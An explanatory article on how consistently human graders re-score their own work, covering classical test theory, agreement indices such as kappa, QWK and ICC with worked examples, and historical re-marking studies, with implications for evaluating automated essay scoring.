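# How consistent human graders are with themselves, and what that means for the limits of machine scoring

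## What does it mean for a grader to be consistent with themselves?

Intrarater reliability is the degree to which one grader gives the same scores when marking the same responses on separate occasions. Suppose a grader gives an essay 4 out of 6 in March, then marks it again in June without seeing the earlier score and gives it 3. The essay, the scale and the marking instructions are the same, so the change must lie in the marking. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a study at California State University in which the same readers scored two essays again a year later, mixed into a very large batch. The study used a six-point scale on which a 3 failed and a 4 passed, so a single point could decide whether an essay passed. The readers repeated their earlier score in only 20 per cent of cases.

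Interrater reliability is how closely different graders' scores for the same responses match. People have worried about it since at least 1888, when Edgeworth published an estimate of how much the results of competitive examinations depend on which of several equally competent examiners happens to mark the work. He refers back to this estimate in *Problems in Probabilities*. In 1912 Starch and Elliott gave copies of one English paper to 142 teachers, and the marks ran from 50 to 98 per cent.

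But each of those teachers marked the paper only once, so we can't tell from the spread in their marks whether they held settled but conflicting views of what the paper deserved, or whether many of them would have given a different mark a week later. The usual way to find out is to have the same people mark the same work again.

Researchers who label texts for analysis call one person's consistency over time "stability". *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes this term from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, along with "reproducibility" (consistency between people) and "accuracy" (closeness to a given standard). The paper adds that poor stability damages both reproducibility and accuracy.

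### The classical model

Most of the arithmetic of marking reliability comes from classical test theory, which dates back to Charles Spearman's work of 1904. The theory treats an observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the score the grader wrote down. T is the true score, the average a response would get over all qualified graders and occasions. E is the error, the difference between X and T. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies the model to essays with the standard assumptions: errors average out to zero, are uncorrelated with true scores (so graders are no more prone to overmark good essays than weak ones), and are uncorrelated between graders.

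Nobody can observe T. But if the assumptions hold, the variance of the observed scores, which is a measure of how spread out they are, is simply the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is then a ratio:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

The ratio is 1 when the scores contain no error and 0 when they contain only error. Researchers estimate it by correlating two sets of scores for the same responses. If both sets have the same variance, the correlation equals the variance they share divided by the total variance of one set.

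*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in the current handbook of the National Council on Measurement in Education, defines reliability broadly as the consistency of observed scores over replications of a measurement procedure. It treats reliability coefficients as only one way of measuring that consistency. Anyone measuring the reliability of marking has to choose what counts as a replication. It might be marking by another grader, or by the same grader on another day, and these give different coefficients.

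### Dividing the error

Classical theory and Uto's model both combine all error into one term. We need to split that term in two to see why a grader's agreement with themselves differs from their agreement with a colleague.

A grader's departure from the true score has two parts. The first, the stable personal difference, recurs each time that grader marks the same response. When Starch and Elliott found even wider disagreement over a mathematics paper than over English, they suggested that some teachers had marked down its untidy appearance while others ignored it. A teacher who penalises untidiness in March will presumably do so again in June. The second part, occasion error, changes when the same grader marks the same response again, for example because of a lapse of attention or a misread sentence.

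A grader may also be severe, taking two marks off every score. We can set severity aside for now because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the variance or the correlation, though it does affect some other agreement indices.

In an invented example, a grader marks a large set of essays out of 100, and the scores have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 marks). True differences between the essays account for 60 of that variance, stable personal differences for 15 and occasion error for 25. The breakdown is the same for every grader.

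If one grader marks the whole set twice, both sets of scores contain the true differences and the differences that come from the grader's personal views. Only the occasion error changes, so the two sets correlate at (60 + 15)/100 = 0.75, which is the intrarater figure. If two graders mark the set once each, their scores share only the true differences, because each grader has their own views. Their scores correlate at 60/100 = 0.60, which is the interrater figure.

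In the example, the difference between two scores for the same essay would have a standard deviation of about 7 marks if the same grader gave both, and about 9 marks if two different graders did.

The intrarater figure is normally higher than the interrater figure. Anything in an essay that leads two graders towards the same score also leads one grader towards the same score twice, and a single grader brings the same personal tastes to both readings. The two figures are equal only when graders have no stable personal differences.

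Graders normally agree better with themselves than with colleagues, but some graders are less steady than others. A sufficiently erratic grader agrees better with a steady colleague than with themselves. For example, if a grader's occasion error variance is 125 instead of 25, their two sets of scores correlate at only 75/200, or about 0.38, while their correlation with an ordinary colleague is about 0.42.

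Most published figures show, as expected, that graders agree with themselves more than with each other. Plonsky and Derrick (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Reliability Coefficients in Second Language Research*, collected 2,244 reliability estimates from 537 articles and found a median of 0.95 for intrarater reliability and 0.92 for interrater reliability. The gap is small, and the medians combine different studies and indices, so they are weak evidence about any one group of graders.

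*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, though it is not about essays. The researchers paid 16 online workers to label short texts in four tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, and then to label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2 per cent of the time and matched one another's 66.7 per cent of the time, and in all four tasks they agreed with themselves more often than with each other. Both rates are probably lower than they would be for typical texts, because the researchers had picked texts that earlier labellers disagreed about.

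### What the interrater figure leaves out

Very different graders can produce the same interrater correlation of 0.60. The table keeps the true variance at 60 and divides the remaining 40 in three ways.

| True differences | Stable personal differences | Occasion error | Intrarater correlation | Interrater correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 15 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
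| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If there is no occasion error, each grader would give the same essay the same score every time, and graders disagree only because they have different views of what good writing is. Their disagreement comes entirely from inconsistency in their own scoring if there are no stable personal differences between them.

The split affects how much it helps to have a different grader do the second reading. In the 60/15/25 case, averaging two readings by the same grader halves the occasion error but leaves the personal differences unchanged, so the true share of the variance rises from 60 per cent to about 69. Averaging single readings by two graders halves both kinds of error, and the true share rises to 75 per cent. If all the error were occasion error, it would make no difference who did the second reading.

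Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the same logic to diagnose why people disagree about an item. They proposed that if people disagree with each other but hold steady over time, the item is probably a matter of legitimate opinion. If people also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. In their own test, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other about the sorting, so the test may have been too crude to settle much. The variance arithmetic is unaffected, because it concerns whole sets of scores and does not depend on why a particular item causes trouble.

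Both correlations also depend on the essays being marked. Meadows and Billington stress that reliability is a property of a particular group's scores, and that it rises when the group is more varied. Suppose the same graders, with the same variances of 15 and 25, mark essays from a selective class whose true scores have a variance of only 20. The intrarater correlation drops from 0.75 to 0.58 and the interrater correlation from 0.60 to 0.33, even though the graders are marking as consistently as before. This makes it risky to compare coefficients across studies.

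### Why developers of scoring software care

An automated scoring system is software that assigns scores to written responses. Uto traces the development of these systems from regression on hand-picked text features, to neural networks that learn features from scored essays, to large language models that can score with few or no training examples.

Developers usually use human scores twice. They train a system on essays that people have marked, adjusting it until its predictions come close to the human scores. Then they test it by comparing its scores with human scores on other essays. Even when a language model needs no scored examples, developers still use human scores to test it. In the public datasets that researchers use for these tests, the target is often the mean or sum of scores from more than one grader, commonly two.

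Scoring systems are trained on human scores in the hope that the graders' errors cancel out. If those errors average zero for every essay, a system that minimises its squared error against the human scores is in effect learning to predict true scores. In testing, however, each of the system's scores is compared with a human score that still contains its own error. Even a system that had learned every true score would appear to be wrong whenever the human score was off, which is why some researchers speak of a ceiling on measured agreement.

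The difference between errors that come from a grader's personal habits and errors that vary by occasion therefore matters to developers. Software trained on one grader's marks could in principle learn that grader's penalty for untidy structure, for example, because the structure is visible in the text, but it could not learn to predict a lapse of attention on a particular afternoon, which leaves no trace in the essay. Uto's single error term does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

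### Why so few people measure it

Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, writes that researchers seldom have graders mark the same essays twice, both because it costs money and because the two readings are not independent.

Intrarater reliability costs more to measure than interrater reliability. High-stakes writing tests commonly have two or more graders read each essay anyway, so interrater figures require no extra grading. Intrarater figures require paying graders to score the same essays again. Researchers often use the correlation between graders as a substitute for self-consistency, which in the 60/15/25 example would mean reporting 0.60 for graders whose real figure is 0.75.

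Independence is the harder problem, because more money does not solve it. A grader who remembers an essay may also remember its score, or the impression that led to it. If memory carries 10 of the 25 units of occasion error from the first marking into the second, the two sets of scores correlate at (60 + 15 + 10)/100 = 0.85, and the grader looks more consistent than they are. A long delay weakens memory but gives the grader time to change in other ways. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* repeats a different objection from Krippendorff, that re-marking lengthens the task and so invites carelessness, distraction and looser standards.

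As a result, few studies report intrarater reliability. Cohen cites Jonsson and Svingby, who found in 2007 that only 7 of the 75 studies in their database reported it, while most reported interrater reliability. The measure is even rarer in research on language software, where Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it. They concede that many of the 80,000 had no use for the measure, but the number is still tiny. Fifteen of the 56 papers gave too little information to establish how long labellers waited before relabelling items, and most of the rest had people relabel items within the same session, when their memory of the first labels was freshest.

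Some of this reflects a general reluctance to report any kind of reliability. Zhao and Plonsky (2024), in *Reliability*, note that across 14 research syntheses on second-language learning, the share of studies giving any reliability estimate ranged from 6 to 64 per cent. The high medians that Plonsky and Derrick found come from the researchers who did report, and researchers with good figures may well have been more likely to do so.

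### Consistency is not correctness

A grader can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Someone who gives every essay a 4 will repeat every score exactly on re-marking but tell the candidates nothing about their writing. If the grader in the example had no occasion error, only the variance components of 60 and 15 would remain. The two sets of scores would then correlate at 1.00, but a fifth of the variance would still reflect that grader's own preferences. Zhao and Plonsky make the general point that reliable responses consistently reflect the same thing, which may not be what the researcher set out to measure.

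The true score may not be correct either. It is an average over graders, so if nearly all of them overrate long essays, the average for those essays will be too high. Cohen avoids this by defining the true score as the rating an essay should get under the scoring rubric, but then its correctness depends entirely on the rubric and on graders reading it in the same way.

Reliability is still necessary, since a mark that changes radically from one day to the next cannot be a valid measure of anything. But Meadows and Billington observe that a stricter marking scheme may raise reliability and lower validity, for instance by preventing graders from giving high marks to a good answer that the scheme's writers did not expect.

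## How is agreement between two markings computed?

In this invented example, a grader scores ten essays from 1 to 6, then scores them again some weeks later without seeing the first scores.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First marking | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Second marking | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
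| Change | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the second marking of the ten essays, five keep their score and five lose one mark, so the average falls from 3.5 to 3.0. For these scores, two common indices of agreement, both calculated correctly, come out at 0.39 and 0.97.

### Counting matches

Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the identical score both times, here 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent. Adjacent agreement is the share whose two scores lie no more than one mark apart. All ten essays qualify, so it is 100 per cent. (Some researchers use "adjacent" only for scores exactly one mark apart, which would make it 50 per cent here.)

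A grader using a six-point scale will repeat some scores by chance, and how many depends on how often the grader uses each score. This grader gave a 1 to one essay in ten at the first marking and to two in ten at the second. If we shuffled both sets of scores and paired them at random, both scores in a pair would be 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Adding the probabilities for all six scores gives a 0.18 chance of an exact match. The corresponding figure for scores within one mark is 0.50, so adjacent agreement would be about 50 per cent even if the two markings were unrelated.

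*Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* (Powers, 2000) examined this problem using the scores of roughly the first 1,500 people to take the writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. Powers concluded that testing programmes should routinely report a chance-corrected index as well as simple percentages of agreement.

The best known of these is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

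kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the ten essays, kappa is (0.50 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.39. Kappa is 1 when every score matches, 0 when the scores match as often as they would by chance, and negative when they match less often.

Correcting for chance can make kappa low even when a grader hardly ever changes a decision. This happens when the grader gives nearly everyone the same score, because chance agreement is then high. For a grader who repeats 90 out of 100 pass/fail decisions, kappa is 0.80 if half the essays pass each time, but 0.44 if nine-tenths pass each time.

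*Intrarater Reliability* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which a student examined 100 people twice for lung abnormalities and reached the same verdict on 89 of them. Kappa is about 0.67, because the student found abnormalities in most people both times, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Another index, which assumes chance would spread the verdicts evenly over the categories, gives 0.78. No observation can show which assumption about chance is right, because nobody knows how many of the 89 verdicts the student would have repeated by guessing.

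Kappa also gives no credit for near misses. Jacob Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by allowing some disagreements to count for more than others. In quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference under random pairing)

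The two scores are the same for five of the ten essays and differ by 1 for the other five, so the observed average squared difference is 0.5. Pairing every first score with every second score gives 100 combinations, with an average squared difference of 4.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/4.5 = 0.89.

To see how much the weights matter, suppose the grader had given essay J a 1 at the second marking instead of a 5. The grader would still have changed five scores, but one would now drop from the top of the scale to the bottom. Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.39 to 0.40, because the extra 1 lowers the chance agreement. QWK would fall from 0.89 to 0.41.

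### Correlating the two sets of scores

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

correlation = covariance / (standard deviation of first scores × standard deviation of second scores)

The covariance is high when essays that score above average at one marking also do so at the other. Here it is 2.22, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, 1.58 and 1.49, gives a correlation of 0.94.

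Two markings can correlate highly even when their scores differ, because subtracting a constant from every score in one marking leaves the correlation unchanged. In *Measuring Essay Assessment* (Kayapınar, 2014), one grader's two markings correlated at 0.88, but only 3 of the 44 essays got the same mark out of 100 both times.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance due to differences between responses rather than error. It has several versions because researchers disagree about what to count as error, or need to count different things. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) sets out six, and *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) extends the list to ten. The two that matter most for re-marking are the consistency ICC, which leaves out any general shift in scores between the markings, and the absolute-agreement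 ICC, which counts that shift as error.

Both come from an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the scores by source. The twenty scores average 3.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 43.75. Differences between the essays account for 41.25 of this total, and the average drop of half a mark from one marking to the other accounts for 1.25. The remaining 1.25 is residual, meaning neither the differences between essays nor the drop explains it.

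Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, gives three mean squares:

- essays: B = 41.25/9 = 4.583
- markings: M = 1.25/1 = 1.25
- residual: R = 1.25/9 = 0.139

With n essays and k markings, the two coefficients are:

consistency ICC = (B − R) / (B + (k − 1)R)

absolute-agreement ICC = (B − R) / (B + (k − 1)R + k(M − R)/n)

With ten essays and two markings, the consistency ICC is 4.444/4.722 = 0.94. The absolute-agreement ICC adds a term for the shift to the denominator, giving 4.444/4.944 = 0.90. QWK also includes the shift, so its value of 0.89 is close to the absolute-agreement ICC. The small gap between QWK and the absolute-agreement ICC comes from small-sample corrections and shrinks as the number of essays grows.

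In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend reporting both ICCs when there is a shift, because the two give complementary information about reliability. They treat a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC as a sign of a shift, and divide M by R to check whether it could be due to chance. For the ten essays the ratio is 9.0, and a ratio that large would occur only about 1.5 per cent of the time if the grader had no tendency to mark lower on the second occasion. With thousands of essays the same test would detect a shift too small to matter, so looking at the size of the shift is useful as well.

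An older, simpler ICC does not separate the shift from the residual error. Gwet uses it for repeated scores from a single grader, and it also gives 0.90 for the ten essays. But Liljequist and colleagues show that it estimates neither consistency nor absolute agreement correctly when there is a shift, and they advise against using it in that case.

The choice of version can matter far more than it does here. Shrout and Fleiss give an example in which four judges rate the same six targets, with some judges much harsher than others. Their six coefficients for those 24 ratings range from 0.17 to 0.91. For a single judge's rating, consistency is 0.71 and absolute agreement is 0.29.

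The 0.91 in that example is Cronbach's alpha, which test developers normally use to see how well the items in a test hang together. If we treat two markings as two items, the usual formula is:

alpha = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the variances at each marking / variance of the essays' total scores)

The variances at the two markings are 2.50 and 2.22, and the totals have a variance of 9.17, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 4.72/9.17) = 0.97. Shrout and Fleiss note that alpha equals the consistency ICC for an average of k scores. Alpha therefore describes the reliability of the average of both markings, which is steadier than either marking alone. If candidates are scored from a single marking, the relevant figure is 0.94, and 0.97 overstates the reliability of their scores.

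The overstatement can be much larger. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the average rating of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, but the researcher drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30.

Like every other index in this section, alpha for one grader's two markings counts stable personal differences as consistency. In the earlier 60/15/25 example, alpha would be 0.86, well above the true share of 69 per cent.

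### Expressing the error in marks

None of these coefficients shows how many marks a score is likely to be out by. The standard error of measurement does. It is the standard deviation of the errors, and Meadows and Billington give the usual formula:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Averaging the variances of the two markings gives a standard deviation of 1.54. With the consistency ICC as the reliability, the standard error is 1.54 × √(1 − 0.941) = 0.37 marks. With only two markings, a shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the changes (0.53) by √2. The √2 is needed because each change contains the error from two markings.

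This figure excludes the half-mark shift. With the shift included, the square root of the average squared change is 0.71 marks, and dividing that by √2 gives 0.50 marks.

The standard error depends on which reliability is used to calculate it. In the 60/15/25 example, where scores had a standard deviation of 10, the intrarater reliability of 0.75 gives a standard error of 5 marks. Using the interrater reliability of 0.60 raises it to 6.3 marks, because stable differences between graders then count as error too.

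The repeatability coefficient answers a related question, which is how far apart two markings of the same essay might reasonably be:

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × standard error

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of pairs of scores should differ by less than this value. For the ten essays, it is 1.03 marks with the shift removed and 1.39 with it included. The grader gives only whole marks, so by either figure a change of one mark is ordinary, while a change of two would be unusual enough to justify looking at the essay again.

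### Why the same scores look both poor and excellent

Kappa is low because the grader changed half the scores, and kappa counts a small change the same as a large one. The correlation is high because every change was small compared with the differences between the essays. Essay J scored much higher than essay A at both markings, and losing a mark hardly affects that. The half-mark drop in the average also has no effect on the correlation, the consistency ICC or alpha.

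The spread of the essays strongly affects this, as it did with the selective class in the earlier example. Suppose we keep only the four essays that got a 3 or a 4 at the first marking (D, E, F and G). Their scores and the half-mark drop are the same as before.

| Index | All ten essays | Essays D to G only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.20 |
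| QWK | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Standard error, shift removed | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Standard error, shift included | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The grader's behaviour hasn't changed, but QWK has dropped from 0.89 to 0.50. The percentages don't change, and the standard error barely does. Kappa also falls, because more matches occur by chance when fewer scores are in use.

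A testing programme can raise its reported reliability by including a few very weak and very strong essays in its re-marking study.

The standard error is more comparable across groups, but it isn't a fixed property of a grader either. Meadows and Billington cite Fan and Yin, who found more measurement error in a weaker group's scores than in a stronger group's, even after allowing for the difference in spread. Fan and Yin studied test scores in general, but a grader might likewise be less consistent with weak or unusual essays, and a single standard error for the whole scale would hide that difference.

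### Which index to use

A candidate who wants to know whether a second marking would give the same score needs the exact agreement. A candidate who cares only about passing is more concerned with the pass or fail decision. The ten-essay grader changed five scores, but with a pass mark of 4, only essay G's fall from 4 to 3 changes a result. Meadows and Billington report Dylan Wiliam's argument that for tests with a fixed standard, reliability should mean the proportion of people placed on the correct side of that standard, because ordinary coefficients also penalise errors that have no consequences.

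A candidate or examination board that wants to know how far to trust a score needs the standard error. The repeatability coefficient is more convenient for judging whether a particular change is unusual. Both are in marks, which makes them easier to interpret than a unitless coefficient, but it also means we can't use them to compare a six-point scale with a 100-point scale unless we first convert the scores to a common scale.

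Correlation-type indices are suitable when the scores are meant to tell essays apart. The main decision in choosing an index is whether a shift in scores between markings counts as error. Koo and Li (2016) say in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that researchers should always use absolute agreement for one person's repeated measurements, because repeated measurements that don't agree are meaningless. In the 1970s, the statistician John Bartko similarly held that consistency was never an appropriate way to define any raters' reliability.

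Shrout and Fleiss thought this went too far. If one judge rates everything and a researcher only wants to know how the ratings correlate with another variable, a constant shift in the ratings doesn't change the correlation.

Koo and Li's rule is a sensible default for essays, but it has exceptions. If a grader marks a whole year group in one sitting and the school uses the marks only to rank the pupils, being half a mark harsher that week affects everyone equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the grader marks half of them in March and half in June, and is half a mark harsher in June, the June pupils are at a disadvantage, so absolute agreement is the right measure. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of faces. A shift in the ratings matters little to a researcher choosing the highest-rated faces, but it matters to one choosing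 all faces above a set score.

Researchers must also choose whether to treat the graders or occasions in a study as a sample from a larger population ("random") or as the only ones of interest ("fixed"). In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark criticize several methodological articles for confusing this choice with the choice between agreement and consistency. They also argue that treating raters as fixed is rarely if ever appropriate in an interrater study.

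In a re-marking study, the two markings are two occasions, and we usually want to know how steady the grader would be on other days as well. That is a reason to treat the occasions as random effects. Koo and Li recommend fixed effects for re-marking because one grader's scores tell us little about other graders. They note that the calculation is identical either way and only the interpretation differs.

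QWK is a reasonable choice for a short scale of whole marks where large errors are much worse than small ones. It weights errors by their square, so a three-mark error counts as much as nine one-mark errors, and a testing programme might have good reason to prefer another ratio. Because QWK depends heavily on the spread of the essays, it is best to report exact agreement and the average change alongside it.

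### Why labels such as "good" are a weak guide

Many researchers translate a coefficient into a word. For kappa, the usual scheme comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and made them to keep their wording consistent in one example, in which two neurologists classified the records of patients who might have multiple sclerosis.

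Under their scheme, the ten-essay grader's agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by QWK. Ten Hove and colleagues note that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the index, which would allow researchers to search for the coefficient that makes their scoring method look best.

There are also competing schemes for interpreting the ICC. Koo and Li suggest calling values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, values from 0.75 to 0.90 good, and anything higher excellent. The review *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* reports that most researchers follow a different scheme, in which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. An ICC of 0.70 is therefore moderate or good, and one of 0.80 is good or excellent, depending on the scheme.

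Even a coefficient labelled "excellent" may be too low for a test's purpose. Meadows and Billington report Wiliam's calculation that with a reliability of 0.95, national tests for 14-year-olds in England would still put 24 per cent of pupils at the wrong level. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the pupils as a result, which general labels cannot take into account.

### How many essays are enough?

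Ten essays are enough to illustrate the formulas but far too few to assess a grader, because the same grader re-marking a different ten could easily have produced very different figures. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of values for the grader's long-run figure that are reasonably compatible with the data. The table shows these intervals for three results and four study sizes, with each essay marked twice.

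| Essays re-marked | Exact agreement of 50% | Consistency ICC of 0.75 | Consistency ICC of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| 30 | 31% to 69% | 0.54 to 0.87 | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| 300 | 44% to 56% | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.93 to 0.95 |

The ranges for the ICC come from a formula in Shrout and Fleiss, and they are narrower for higher coefficients. Other indices are just as uncertain. Kappa for the ten essays could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.76. This range is rough because it uses a standard error meant for large samples, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt derived in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* to replace earlier, mistaken formulas. The standard error of measurement, with the shift removed, could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68 marks.

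The estimate of the absolute-agreement ICC is less precise. Its range for the ten essays is about 0.40 to 0.98, because the study contains only one shift, from the first marking to the second, which gives very little information about how much the grader's severity varies between occasions. Re-marking more essays on the same two occasions doesn't help much. With 100 essays and the same pattern of error, the lower limit would rise only to about 0.56. A better estimate requires the grader to mark on more occasions.

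Uncertainty of this size matters when a testing programme uses the results to plan its marking. Suppose it finds an ICC of 0.75 for a single marking and wants to raise this to 0.90 by averaging several markings by the same grader. That estimate implies that three markings are enough. Shrout and Fleiss advise planning from the lower confidence limit instead, which would mean five markings if the study had 100 essays and 25 if it had ten.

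Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied samples as a rule of thumb. With 30 samples, a coefficient around 0.75 still has a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.87, which runs from moderate to good on their scheme. They therefore recommend judging reliability by the whole interval. If the samples are more varied than the essays the grader normally marks, the coefficient will be too high for normal use.

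When the total number of markings is fixed, it is usually better to re-mark more essays than to mark the same ones many times. Gwet simulated different ways of dividing the markings and found that, for coefficients above 0.5, two to four per subject gave the most precise estimate. He also found that coefficients below 0.80 are generally hard to estimate precisely.

A study of one grader, however large, can't measure how much graders differ in consistency. Including several graders helps, but pooling all their pairs of scores into a single correlation makes them look more consistent than they are, because a severe grader gives low scores both times and a lenient grader gives high scores both times. In the 60/15/25 example, if differences in severity added 20 to the variance, the pooled correlation would be 95/120, or 0.79, although each grader's own figure was still 0.75. Gwet's solution is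 to have every grader mark every response the same number of times, which makes it possible to separate the differences between graders from each grader's own inconsistency.

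## How often do graders change their own scores?

In the best-known re-marking study, experienced graders changed 44 per cent of their own verdicts. Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes ran the study for an international inquiry into examinations. They used 15 history scripts from the School Certificate, which pupils in England then sat at about 16. They paid 14 graders at the usual rates to give each script a mark out of 96 and a verdict of Failure, Pass or Credit. Later they sent the same graders the same scripts, with no trace of the first marking. The Timaru Herald's *Chance of Pass* (1935) gives the delay as 12 to 19 months.

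The graders changed 92 of their 210 verdicts. The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* (1936), a review of the published results, reports that nine of these changes moved a candidate by two classes, between Failure and Credit. One grader's two marks for the same script differed by 30. The reviewer singles out a grader who changed 8 of 15 verdicts, but this was not unusual, since the average was between six and seven.

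All 15 scripts had originally received the same middling mark from the examining authority. This made changed verdicts more likely, because a script near the boundary between Pass and Credit can cross it after a change of one or two marks, while a brilliant script will earn a Credit almost every time. The rate of changed verdicts across a whole year's candidates would presumably have been lower than 44 per cent. The scripts probably still differed in quality, though, because the original marking also contained error.

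If the graders had given out the three verdicts at random and in equal numbers, a third would have matched by chance. The observed agreement was 0.56, so the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is (0.56 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.34. Kappa would be lower if the graders used one verdict much more than the others.

The readers in the California State University study, which White published in 1984, did worse still, repeating only 20 per cent of their scores on the six-point scale. Meadows and Billington also report that 58 per cent of the second scores were within one point of the first and 83 per cent within two, so about one in six moved by three points or more. If both scores had been random, with all six equally likely, 17 per cent would have matched, 44 per cent would have been within one point and 67 per cent within two, so the readers did only a little better than chance. But White used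 only two essays, which may have been unusually hard to score, and even a large number of readers can't make up for having so few essays.

A recent study had the same weakness. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to grade first-year Java programs. Each used the course's rubric to grade two batches of 20, with one program from the first batch repeated in the second. For the repeats, the researchers chose programs of typical size, theme and grade. To keep a familiar program from arousing suspicion, they warned the graders that some programs might be nearly identical because students had written them in pairs or small groups.

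The graders gave each program four letter grades, for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, on a 14-step scale from F to A++. Six graders noticed that one program appeared twice. Of the 22 who didn't, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

A grader who repeated each grade half the time, independently of the others, would repeat all four only once in sixteen attempts, so this doesn't mean that graders rarely repeat a grade. The average changes are more informative. They were 1.79 steps for correctness, 1.57 for documentation, 1.36 for readability and 1.25 for elegance. Only about a tenth of all grades in the study were below B−, so graders mostly used the top seven steps, and a change of nearly two steps is large on so short a scale. The averages also include the six graders who noticed the duplicate. One of them suspected plagiarism and changed both sets of grades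 to F, which counts as perfect consistency.

The graders were least consistent with themselves about correctness, even though it was the quality on which they agreed with one another most, although still not well. This is surprising, because whether a program works sounds like a more objective question than whether it is elegant. Messer and colleagues suggest that these experienced programmers had settled preferences about style. If so, differences over elegance were more often stable personal differences than those over correctness were.

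Most of the graders were unaware of their inconsistency. In interviews afterwards, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently, and 20 had gone back over their grades to check, some only briefly. But 21 had never graded before. The less experienced graders changed their grades more, but only three people had more than a year's experience, which is too few to show how much experience helps.

### How many marks do scores move?

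The share of changed verdicts doesn't measure how much the underlying marks changed. Daniel Starch, who had shown with Elliott how widely teachers disagree about a single paper, measured the size of such changes in the 1910s and described the experiment in his textbook *Educational Psychology*. Seven instructors re-marked their own papers on a 100-point scale without knowing their earlier marks. The two marks differed by 2.2 points on average, or by 1.75 after Starch removed the effect of instructors becoming slightly harsher or more lenient overall.

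Starch then used the result to explain why teachers disagree with each other. When ten instructors in one department marked the same ten English papers, their marks differed from each paper's mean by an average of 5.3 points, or 4.3 after he adjusted for how severely each instructor graded. He attributed 1.75 of those 4.3 points, about two-fifths, to graders' inconsistency with themselves, and the remaining 2.55 to teachers giving different credit for the same things.

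This is probably too high, because independent errors combine by adding their squares. If we square both figures, inconsistency accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining disagreement. Either way, Starch's instructors agreed with themselves much better than with their colleagues. He estimated that two papers had to differ by six or seven points before three-quarters of teachers would agree on which was better. A difference of about two points was enough for a single teacher, comparing the papers repeatedly, to be that consistent. He concluded that a teacher marking only by their own standards could use a scale about three times as fine.

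An average change of 2.2 points out of 100 matters because instructors used little of the scale. Eight of the ten English papers had average marks between 79 and 89. With marks this close, changes of two or three points could easily reverse the order of several pairs of papers.

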